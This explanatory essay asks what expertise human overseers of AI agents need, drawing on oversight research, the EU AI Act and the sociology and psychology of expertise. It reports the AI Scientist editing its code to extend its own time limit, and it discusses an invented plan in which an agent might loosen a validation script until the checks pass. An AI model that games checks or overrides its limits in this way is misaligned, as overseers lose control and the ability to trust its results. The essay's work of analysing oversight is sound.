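# What Kind of Expertise a Human Overseer of an AI Agent Needs

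## What supervising an AI agent asks of a person

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with tools. A chatbot asked how to move house gives advice, while an agent given the same request, a web browser and a credit card could book the van. Agents can also edit files, run code, send messages and spend money, so companies and lawmakers want a person to keep watch over them. This person, called the overseer or supervisor, has the duty and the power to approve, change or stop what the agent does.

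There is much more agreement that AI agents should have human overseers than on what those overseers need to know. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the usual candidates are experts in the field where the system works, who can judge whether its outputs are accurate, and people specially trained to detect AI failures. A ward doctor and an AI tester would probably notice different things in the same plan. Which of them should have the authority to stop the agent depends on what the oversight job involves.

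### From goal to plan to action

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a language model joined to an action layer, which connects it to files, databases, websites and other software. The user states a goal in plain language. The model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan of steps, which the action layer carries out. The model then receives whatever comes back, such as a result, an error message or a notice that a file is missing, and may revise the remaining steps.

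People routinely hand actions over to machines, but with an agent they also hand over discretion, Passi and Singh's word for the judgment about what procedure to follow. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". When the model turns the goal into a plan, it may misread the request or make a wrong assumption about something the request left out. When the agent carries out the plan, a tool can fail, or the agent can meet an obstacle and improvise.

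One example is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Users could limit how long each experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had read only a sensible-looking plan for those experiments would have had little reason to expect that.

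### A hospital moves its records

An invented case makes the overseer's problem easier to see. A hospital wants to move its patient records from an ageing database to a new one. The IT department gives the job to an agent, which returns this plan:

1. Pause the nightly export jobs, so that nothing interferes with the copy.
2. Copy all records to the new database, merging the results from the hospital's two laboratories into one table.
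3. Run the validation script. If checks fail, adjust the script and run it again.
4. Back up the old database, then delete it to free storage.
5. Test a restore from the backup and switch all staff to the new system.

Most of this reads like ordinary IT work, and some of it is good practice. It has four faults.

Fault A is in step 2, which merges the laboratory results even though the two laboratories record some values in different units. For example, some laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre, and one of the first unit equals about 18 of the second. A reading of 20 is dangerously high in the first unit and dangerously low in the second. If the merged column doesn't show units, a doctor cannot tell which one a reading uses.

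Fault B is that the agent would delete the old database in step 4, before testing a restore (rebuilding a working database from the backup) in step 5. Backups are sometimes incomplete or unreadable, and if this one is, the records will be lost.

Fault C is easy to miss because it lies in the word "adjust" in step 3. The validation script compares the new database with the old one and reports any mismatch. Adjusting it could mean fixing a bug in the script or loosening the checks until they pass, much as the AI Scientist tried to loosen its time limit.

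Fault D is in the first and dullest line of the plan. Most staff don't know that one of the nightly exports feeds the wards' drug-interaction alerts, which warn doctors when they prescribe two medicines that are dangerous together. While the export is paused, the alerts run on old data and nobody sees an error message.

At first sight, someone who works with laboratory results might catch A, someone who has lived through a lost backup might catch B, and someone who knows the habits of agents might catch C. It is harder to say who would catch D, because that fault depends on how one particular hospital has connected its systems.

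All four make the plan unsafe, meaning that it would cause serious harm if the agent carried it out, whether or not it reached its goal. A poor plan is one that is slow or expensive, or that fails. Plans are often both unsafe and poor, which makes the two easy to confuse. If the agent proposed to copy the records one at a time over three weeks, the plan would be poor, but no patient would come to harm. Under the plan above, the agent could finish copying every record on Sunday night, within budget, and a doctor could still treat a patient on Monday based on a misread glucose value. An overseer who asks only whether the plan will work could therefore approve it.

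### Before, during and after

A person can step in at three points. Passi and Singh, who observed a computational biology laboratory as it tested agents, call them steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Steering happens before the agent starts and consists of configuration and guidance. Configuration means setting limits on what the agent can access, what it can spend and which actions need approval. Guidance means revising the plan with the agent, supplying context and breaking a large task into smaller ones. Configuration can sometimes replace vigilance. If the hospital doesn't let the agent delete anything until a restore has succeeded, fault B can do no damage even if every reader of the plan misses it. But somebody still has to foresee that kind of accident when setting the permissions.

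Monitoring happens while the agent works. The overseer watches its actions, approves intermediate results and can halt the run. This is the first chance to see what "adjust the script" means in practice, because the agent decides that only when a check fails. An audit could also show it, but only after the agent had deleted the old database. Monitoring is hard because the agent acts quickly and may change its plan as it goes, so the plan the overseer approved at nine o'clock may not be the one the agent is following at ten.

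Auditing comes after the run, when the overseer reconstructs what the agent did and corrects it where possible. Passi and Singh illustrate the labour involved with a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two cities among the birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log was 7,230 words long. An audit can also come too late. It might reveal fault A in time for someone to repair the table, but if the old database is gone and the backup is unreadable, it can only establish how that happened.

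Reading the agent's plan beforehand is especially useful because the agent has not yet acted and the overseer can stop it with little loss. However, this review can catch only the problems that the overseer can foresee from a page of text.

### What expertise can supply, and what it cannot

An effective overseer needs more than knowledge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and defines an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold to a degree that suits the setting. The person must be able to do something that would make a real difference (causal power), and must know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose an action that would reduce it (epistemic access). They must also be able to decide on that action and follow through (self-control),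 and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). In this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so the definition reduces to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They treat it as something that helps a person meet the conditions, and they doubt that anyone without it could be effective. They mark which conditions each of sixteen factors tends to help or hurt. Expertise in the field helps epistemic access, as when an experienced physician recognises a wrong diagnosis that a beginner would accept. It sometimes adds causal power too. In the hospital, a database administrator might know how to halt a half-finished copy safely, while a layperson could only press stop and risk corrupting it. They do not link expertise in the field to self-control or intentions. Training for the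 overseer's role could in principle help with all four conditions, since it can also teach people to notice when their attention is slipping and what the job demands of them. They base this mapping on argument and earlier literature rather than an experiment of their own, and they say that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

More domain knowledge can't supply the rest of what an overseer needs. A hospital pharmacist who knows exactly what the nightly export feeds has the epistemic access to catch fault D. If she has no authority to delay the migration, she can't act on what she knows. If she has the authority but only ninety seconds and forty plans to approve, she will probably not reach the line that matters. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure reduces both epistemic access and causal power. If the hospital also judges her on whether the migration finishes by Monday,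 she has a role conflict, and her intentions may no longer fit the job.

Even epistemic access depends only partly on the overseer's expertise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Expertise clearly affects noticing and interpreting, while availability depends mostly on logs, alerts and interfaces. Fault D is awkward here because nothing in the plan's text indicates what the export is for, so an overseer would have to know already or know enough to ask.

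Gaube and colleagues accept both domain experts and people trained to monitor AI as overseers, and say that overseers increasingly need technical knowledge of how AI models behave and err. They also worry that relying on AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to demand human oversight of AI. It does so for systems it classes as high-risk, and it divides the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current wording. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

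- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override it
- intervene, or stop the system safely

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, including the authority our pharmacist lacked. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how much competence is necessary or in what subject, and neither names a qualification, length of experience or test. The five abilities in Article 14 mostly concern the AI system and the overseer's reliance on it. Knowledge of medicine or databases, or of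 how work in those fields causes harm, is only implied by "competence" and perhaps by the duty to interpret outputs correctly.

When the Act was close to adoption, Sterz and colleagues pointed out that its demand for a stop button is concrete, while its demand that overseers understand a system's limitations could mean almost anything. They also observed that Article 14 mentions the system's output but never its input, which is where the mismatched units in the hospital come from. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg likewise found few specifications in the Act in her legal talk at a 2025 research seminar, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The provider has to work out suitable oversight measures, and the deployer has to find suitable people. She left open how the duties apply to more autonomous agents and how to read the exception for systems that perform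 only "a preparatory task". Under that exception, an agent that copies records between databases might well fall outside the high-risk rules.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were running late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside the regulated products that Annex I covers.

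The same regulation relaxed a duty that already applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. They must still support the "AI literacy" of their staff, but they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of it.

### Detection and false alarms

If the law does not define a competent overseer, one might be defined by performance. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for evidence of a problem and steps in once there is enough. Two measures of how well someone does this are the detection rate, which is the share of unsafe plans the overseer stops, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe plans the overseer stops.

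Suppose an overseer reads 1,000 plans, of which 10 are unsafe. She catches 60% of the unsafe plans and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. She therefore catches 6 unsafe plans, misses 4, and raises about 50 false alarms. Only about one in nine of her interventions is justified, even though her false alarm rate is low.

Both numbers are necessary. An overseer who approved all 1,000 plans would be right about 990 of them but useless, because they would miss all 10 unsafe ones. An overseer who stopped every plan would catch all 10, but no work would get done. An overseer can always catch more unsafe plans by becoming more suspicious, but will then also stop more safe ones. The table compares the first overseer with two others, again with invented figures.

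| Overseer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Unsafe plans caught | Unsafe plans missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first overseer | 60% | 5% | 6 | 4 | about 50 |
| More suspicious | 90% | 20% | 9 | 1 | 198 |
| Better at telling plans apart | 90% | 5% | 9 | 1 | about 50 |

The second overseer is only more willing to step in, which anyone can be without learning anything. The third catches as many unsafe plans as the second with a quarter of the false alarms, which requires telling dangerous plans from ones that merely look odd. A kind of expertise is useful for oversight if it helps people perform more like the third overseer. Studies that report only how many errors people caught cannot show whether it does.

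As agents improve, a larger share of an overseer's alarms are false. If one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, the first overseer raises about 50 false alarms while reviewing those 1,000 plans and has a 60% chance of stopping the unsafe one. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that nearly always works correctly can also be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

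## Being able to do the work, and being able to talk about it

People often approve work that they couldn't do themselves. A grant committee, for instance, chooses between experiments that most of its members could not run. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have developed a theory of how such people can judge well. If they are right, an overseer might need to speak a field's language fluently but might not need to be able to do its work. Someone checking a plan for moving a hospital's database might not have to be able to move the database herself.

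### Why sociologists wanted a theory of expertise

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, set out to solve what they call the Problem of Extension, which is where to stop when letting more people into technical decisions. Their own discipline had helped create this problem. In the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists generally assumed that a good scientific training qualified people to speak with authority in their own field and often in others. From the 1970s, sociologists showed that scientists settle controversies partly by social means, and that some people without scientific qualifications have technical knowledge too. These findings were a good reason to let more people into decisions about nuclear power or food safety, but they gave no reason to stop anywhere.

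Their solution was to treat expertise as something real that people acquire through experience in a specialist field. On this view, some people without formal qualifications count as experts, and scientists who speak outside their specialty count as ordinary members of the public.

Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field, gained by long conversation with the people who work in it, without the ability to do the work. Collins and Evans take their main example from sheep farming. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the Cumbrian fells in northern England. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that local farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, which mattered for limiting the damage, but that government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans credit the farmers with contributory expertise,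 the ability to do the work of a field well enough to add to it. The scientists had contributory expertise in a different field, but they lacked the interactional expertise in sheep farming that they needed to take in what the farmers knew.

### From the pub quiz to the laboratory

Physics World's *Spot the physicist* (2008), a sceptical review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes their theory as a ladder. The lowest rung is "beer-mat expertise", which is enough for a pub quiz. The next is what people learn from serious journalism and popular books, and the third is what they learn from original research papers. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, calls this third level primary source knowledge. An educated person with a library and enough patience can reach it. Interactional and contributory expertise are higher because they also require tacit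 knowledge, which people in a field share without writing it down. Newcomers have to learn it by spending time with them.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) tells a story which suggests that someone who has read all the papers in a field can still be far from an expert. Physicists first detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime, in 2015, but Joseph Weber had claimed to find them decades earlier, starting a long controversy. In 1996 he published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, the paper looked like a possible Nobel Prize winner, but when Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that his colleagues ignored the paper, and a reader could not have learned this from the text.

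### Learning a practice by talking about it

Collins came to the theory partly through his own experience. He began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus, but he found that he could talk physics with them over lunch fairly well.

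Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain how talk alone could teach him so much with what they call the separation principle. A community develops its language by doing things together, so there could be no language of tennis if nobody played tennis. But an individual can learn that language, and come to understand the practice, without ever playing. Besides vocabulary, the language includes a sense of which problems are serious and which claims other people will find odd.

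The division of labour makes this less surprising. A specialist in gravitational-wave physics masters one or two practical tasks, such as designing mirror suspensions, and coordinates with everyone else by talking. Like Collins, she understands most of her colleagues' work through conversation. All contributory experts therefore also have interactional expertise, and Collins differs from the mirror designer only in lacking a specialty of his own.

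Collins and Evans print part of an argument from 2000 that shows what this fluency can do. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, was defending its plan for detectors 4 kilometres long. He said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the necessary level, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, so Collins asked whether some sources of noise might appear only with power recycling. Barish agreed that they might, but he regarded such noise as a tedious engineering problem and no threat to the plan.

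Collins had found an assumption that the prototype had not tested, and much of an overseer's work in reviewing a plan is finding such assumptions. He based his case on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, but an outsider who had only read about the project would have struggled to keep the argument going.

### The Imitation Game

Fluency is easy to claim, so Collins and Evans test for it with the Imitation Game, a version of the parlour game that inspired Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a particular group sends questions to two hidden people. One also belongs to the group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong. The pretender passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

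In the best-known experiment, colour-blind people pretended to have ordinary colour vision, and judges could not tell them from people who had it. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins and Evans's explanation that colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People with ordinary vision have not been immersed in the same way in how colour-blind people talk, so they should do worse at pretending to be colour-blind.

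Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note by ear, offers a similar comparison. People who have it grow up among people who don't, so they should find it easy to pass as someone without it, while the reverse should be hard. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, which covers these games, reports that, as expected, judges could not tell people who were well socialised in a group's language from full members, but could pick out those who were not. Collins reports that in a later game, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. The samples were small, but the blind players hadn't learned about sight by seeing.

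Whether someone passes also depends on the judge. Collins and Evans (2016) accept in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that judges who know little about the other group may struggle to think of questions that would expose a pretender.

The gravitational-wave game, which *Nature* reported in 2006, was a harder test. A physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The rules helped him, because they excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited out obvious signs of personal style.

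By 2015 Collins had been attending only about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, including why someone might build a detector underground. This time Collins also recruited other people to answer the questions and mark the answers. Each answer received from 1 mark (does not know the physics) to 4 (knows it), so the maximum was 32. The table shows the average totals.

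| Who answered | Marked by four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by two physicists from other fields | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 11 |
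| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 28 |

The specialists judged Collins nearly as good as the real physicists. The astronomers and astrophysicists scored only slightly better than the social scientists, even though they worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists and at least one of them had attended the physicists' seminars and read their papers for review committees.

### Directors of large science projects

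Fluency could help an overseer do more than pass tests, since some people seem to rely on it to run enormous projects. Gary Sanders was the project manager of LIGO and then of a telescope with a 30-metre mirror. Collins and Sanders wrote an article in 2007 about how such managers do their job, and Collins (2020) uses it in *Interactional Imogen* to support his theory. The managers have to decide which technologies a project should pursue, and their decisions must earn the respect of the scientists who will live with them. Yet the managers generally make no day-to-day technical contribution. Collins thinks they rely mainly on interactional expertise.

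They may also have referred expertise, which people gain in one field and apply to another. Someone who has built one complicated instrument might recognise an unrealistic test schedule for a different one. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives the example of former astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community and had to learn their new colleagues' language before their old knowledge was of use. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) say in *Expertise revisited II* that, in general, technical knowledge transfers successfully only if the person also acquires interactional expertise in the new field. A former network engineer who now runs a hospital's IT department could therefore make a valuable contribution to reviewing a database plan, but only after talking a good deal with database administrators.

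Collins and Evans say it is unclear whether the managers have only interactional expertise or are contributory experts from another field who are using referred expertise. If they are the latter, their success doesn't show that being able to talk about the work is enough, because they had done demanding technical work elsewhere. A manager can also question many specialists who disagree with one another, while the overseer of an agent may have only the plan and the agent's defence of it.

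### Must an overseer be able to do the work?

The theory suggests that someone can review plans without being able to carry them out, because a plan is written in the language of a field, and interactional expertise is enough to judge what practitioners say in that language.

The first premise is true, but a text leaves out whatever its author takes for granted. Collins noticed this when he went through 104 emails he had saved from the first two days after LIGO's detection. The emails came from 45 physicists, and he knew only about 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He often could not tell how seriously to take a message when he didn't know the writer. "Adjust the script" in the hospital plan is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a careful colleague wrote it, it would mean fixing a bug, and a reader who knew her would be right not to worry.

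An agent's omissions are also harder to interpret than a person's. If an experienced administrator at the hospital wrote "pause the nightly exports" without comment, she would probably have checked which systems relied on them. An agent might write the same words because it hadn't found out that any system did.

The second premise is the core of the theory. Its boldest version, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that someone with the fullest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test of language alone. Collins and Evans offer this as a conjecture to provoke research, and they admit that they did not really believe it when they began testing blind people. Collins goes further in *Interactional Imogen*, where he writes that fluent people can make practical judgements as good as practitioners'.

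#### Passing as an expert and catching an expert's mistake

The Imitation Game does not test that claim directly, because a pretender has to produce good answers, whereas an overseer has to spot bad ones. Collins replies that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one, and his own marking in 2015 is the best evidence available here. He gave the gravitational-wave physicists 10 marks more than the astronomers and astrophysicists, while the gap in the specialists' own marking was 8. Collins was a harsh marker overall, but he could still tell strong answers from weak ones.

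Collins also made mistakes. On the question about building underground, he thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. He believed the main benefit was protection from tiny changes in gravity as wind altered the density of the air. Physicists had believed this ten years earlier, but they had since found that the effect was small and that ripples in the ground mattered much more. Collins had missed the change. An overseer who made this mistake would have confidently raised a false alarm. Collins attributed his low marks for another answer to also having lost touch with the field, and for a third to carelessness.

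In this exercise, one man marked a few dozen answers, all of them honest attempts to explain some physics, and nobody had hidden a dangerous step in them. The exercise shows that a fluent outsider can do well at telling people who know a subject from people who don't, but it doesn't measure how often the outsider would catch errors made by people (or agents) who mostly know what they are doing.

#### Knowledge in the body

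The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the second premise. As Collins recounts their long debate, Dreyfus held that nobody could understand a practice without being a virtuoso at it. He therefore had to say that a sports coach who had never played at the highest level could not be any good. Collins replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently and had learned through conversation about many things she could not do.

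Evan Selinger, another philosopher, replied that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, and that she could extrapolate from what she experienced through it. Collins thinks this allows too much, because if extrapolation had no limits, anyone who had practised anything could understand everything, and there would be no specialists. He now accepts that a learner may need some minimal body to acquire any language. That matters for whether computers can understand us, but it doesn't rule out any human overseer.

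The debate with two other critics, Ribeiro and Lima, is more useful to anyone who has to train overseers. Ribeiro and Lima reported that trainees benefited from visiting the place where they would work. Collins and Evans accept that seeing a practice can make learning more efficient, but deny that it is necessary. Efficiency matters to a hospital with six months to prepare an overseer, so it would be wise to let her watch a few migrations.

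#### The physicist from another field

The reviewer in Physics World disagrees with Collins and Evans, arguing that a professional physicist from another field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the Imitation Game. In the reviewer's view, experience of doing physics, with general skills in mathematics, instruments and data, would matter more than knowing which issues the specialists find important. The reviewer also objects to the ban on mathematical questions, which Collins and Evans had defended by saying that many physicists can do without mathematics. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work.

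Collins bases his answer on committees he watched making technical decisions, including high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation. Their members discussed the results of other people's calculations and did none themselves.

The 2015 game also bears on the dispute, because Collins later asked two physicists from another university, one in theoretical optics and one in particle physics, to mark the answers. On average they gave the gravitational-wave physicists 22 marks and every other group 18, a much smaller gap than Collins's own. One marked almost at random, but the other clearly separated the specialists from the rest and was the only marker to put Collins well below them, with 19 marks against 25. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether his style had given him away. This marker, as a working physicist, may also have noticed something that the specialists had been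 too generous to penalise.

Two markers are too few to settle much, and the questions required explanations, which suits a fluent talker. On judging explanations, Collins has somewhat better evidence than the reviewer. But a referee sometimes has to check a derivation, and an overseer sometimes has to check a claim against the data. If the agent reports that all the hospital's records match, an overseer who can write a database query can check that, while one who can only discuss queries has to ask somebody else.

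#### Reading, acting and deciding

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to reading plans. Collins agrees that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by talking about it, and the same is surely true of stopping a half-finished database copy without corrupting it. An overseer who monitors the agent while it works needs either that practical skill or a colleague who has it.

An overseer also has the power to decide, and Collins and Evans are more cautious about this than their theory might suggest. Collins wrote of his argument with Barish that "nothing turns on what I think". Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it, so the decision was his, however well Collins had argued. Collins and colleagues say that in many circumstances a person with purely interactional expertise should not hold the power that goes with a professional's responsibility. Their objection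 is about who answers for the decision, so it would apply even if the outsider understood the physics perfectly. A hospital could meet this objection by making its overseer formally answerable for what she approves, as a project director is.

### A fluent reader of the hospital plan

Suppose the hospital gives the plan to someone who has talked with database administrators every day for ten years but has never moved a database. The theory gives some idea of which faults she would catch, though these are guesses rather than results.

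She would probably catch fault B, the deletion of the old database before anyone has tested a restore, because she would have heard plenty of administrators' stories about backups that turned out to be useless. She might well question the word "adjust" in fault C, since administrators also complain about colleagues who loosen a check to make it pass. But she couldn't learn from them whether an agent is likely to do this unless they had worked with agents.

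Catching Fault A, the mismatched laboratory units, depends partly on knowing how laboratory workers talk, because they discuss units all the time. Someone who knows only how database administrators talk might ask whether the two sets of results have the same columns and be satisfied that they do. Most practising database administrators would be no better placed, because their practical skill doesn't include knowledge of blood glucose.

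The same is true of fault D, the paused export that feeds the drug-interaction alerts. Collins describes fields as nested communities, with physicists inside science, gravitational-wave physicists inside physics, and mirror-suspension designers inside that. The community that knows what this hospital's exports feed might be three people. An excellent administrator who joined the hospital last week would miss the fault, while a ward clerk who has eaten lunch with those three for years might catch it. Catching this fault depends less on being able to do database work than on having talked with the people who know what the exports feed.

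### When the agent is fluent too

People take years to acquire interactional expertise, so someone who talks convincingly about restoring databases has probably spent a long time with people who restore them. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of text and can write fluently about almost any kind of work, including work it does badly. The professional tone of the hospital plan is therefore only weak evidence that whatever produced it can move a database safely.

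In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), experts marked answers to basic questions about gravitational waves. Each answer in one set earned between 6 and 9 marks out of 10, and each answer in another earned between 0 and 2. When summarized, though, the bad answers sound almost as authoritative as the good ones. One bad answer accepts that LIGO has detected genuine signals but interprets them as waves in the vacuum rather than curvature of spacetime. A reader without specialist knowledge would have little reason to prefer either version. In Collins's 2015 game, the social scientists who did not know his work gave every group between 17 and 20 marks out of 32, so they could hardly tell the physicists from anyone else.

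### The need for people who still do the work

Another weakness of the fluent outsider is that she depends on other people continuing to practise. Collins and Evans call interactional expertise parasitical. They suggest that a person's command of a field's language would wither or become distorted if she lost touch with the people who do the work, though they say this idea still needs testing. Collins adds that a group who only talked could never have developed such a language, because they would have had no practice to describe.

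His own mistake about underground detectors shows how this can happen to one person. He thought he could have fixed his technical gaps with a short conversation or a few emails, but relearning whom to trust would have taken years. Both remedies require a working physicist to talk to. If agents took over the hospital's database work and the administrators left, the overseer would still speak the language she had learned from them, but nobody could tell her which parts of it were out of date.

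## How experts notice that something is wrong

An overseer can understand every line of a plan and still not notice that one is dangerous. Psychologists have studied how people notice trouble in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms. Their research suggests which kinds of experience teach this skill, and reviewing agents' plans may not be one of them.

### Two nurses and a sick baby

In *Problem detection* (2004), Klein, Pliske and colleagues retell a story from a neonatal intensive care unit. Near the end of a shift, an experienced nurse who was training a newcomer walked past an incubator, and the baby in it caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. His chart showed an unstable temperature, and his heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier. The trainee said he seemed sleepy. The experienced nurse immediately fetched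 a doctor, who started antibiotics. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The trainee had noticed that the baby's temperature had fallen at each of four readings, so she had turned up the heat in the incubator. She thought the readings meant that the baby was cold, but her instructor took them, along with the other signs, to mean that he was ill.

Klein and colleagues define problem detection as the process by which people first become concerned that events may be going wrong in a way that calls for action. In the fullest earlier account, a model Cowan published in 1986, people compare what they see with what they want, and small discrepancies accumulate until they cross a threshold and people notice them.

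Klein and colleagues object that this leaves out the hardest part, recognising that something is a discrepancy. A bleeding heel is a bad sign only to someone who knows how soon the bleeding should stop. In their account, people understand a situation through a frame, a story that explains what they see and guides what they look for next. The trainee's frame was a baby who needed warming. Her instructor had another frame available, a baby with sepsis, and one glance at the baby's skin made her consider it. She then looked for and found further evidence. Klein and colleagues suggest that in subtle cases like this one, noticing the sign and reframing the situation may be the same mental act.

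They also think experts compare what they see more with what they expect than with what they want. This matters for reading plans, because every step in the hospital's plan does something the hospital wants. A reader would find the faults only by knowing what a careful migration normally looks like.

Expectations also let people notice when something fails to happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US Navy commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew, then noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, and it was. An overseer often needs the same ability, because a missing step can make a plan dangerous.

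Knowledge also helps people explain warnings away. Another nurse was worried about a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking. A quick test put the baby's blood sugar between 45 and 90, above the danger level, but she suspected the test strips or her own technique and repeated the test several times. Eventually a laboratory measured 25, which is very low. She was right to distrust the earlier results, but operators in nuclear power plants and steel mills have explained away readings in the same way and been wrong. They kept to an interpretation that had been reasonable at first, and people who arrived later often saw the problem correctly. Klein and colleagues suspect that experts may be especially prone to this because they are better at accounting for inconvenient data. An overseer who has spent all morning revising a plan with an agent may be wise to have somebody else read the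 final version.

All of this is based on stories, which Klein and colleagues treat as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate records. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interview studies and added a few new interviews with firefighters and surgeons. Interviewees were recalling events whose endings they already knew, and we know the trainee only through her instructor's account. The researchers also concentrated on difficult cases with subtle signs and did not count how often anything happened. None of their cases fitted Cowan's model, but we can't infer from this how often it holds in more ordinary ones. Perhaps most importantly for oversight, we learn little about false alarms from this method, because a nurse who calls a doctor to a healthy baby is unlikely to mention it as a memorable incident.

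### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, the first author of that study, has spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying its failures. The two psychologists worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they define skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. People can develop it only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next, and they have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

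Neonatal nurses meet both conditions, because infections produce early signs and test results soon show whether a nurse was right to worry. Researchers who interviewed these nurses collected some signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

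The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lesson from the feedback it gives them. An experienced early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the infection himself. His predictions came true, which seemed to confirm his intuition.

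Skill may also cover only part of a job. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging hard data such as the money customers owe a company but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends, and confidence is a poor guide. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers. He still felt certain after statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

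Reviewing agents' plans only partly meets the first condition. The hospital plan contains a good cue to fault B, because it lists deleting the old database before testing the backup, but it contains almost no cue to fault D, the paused export.

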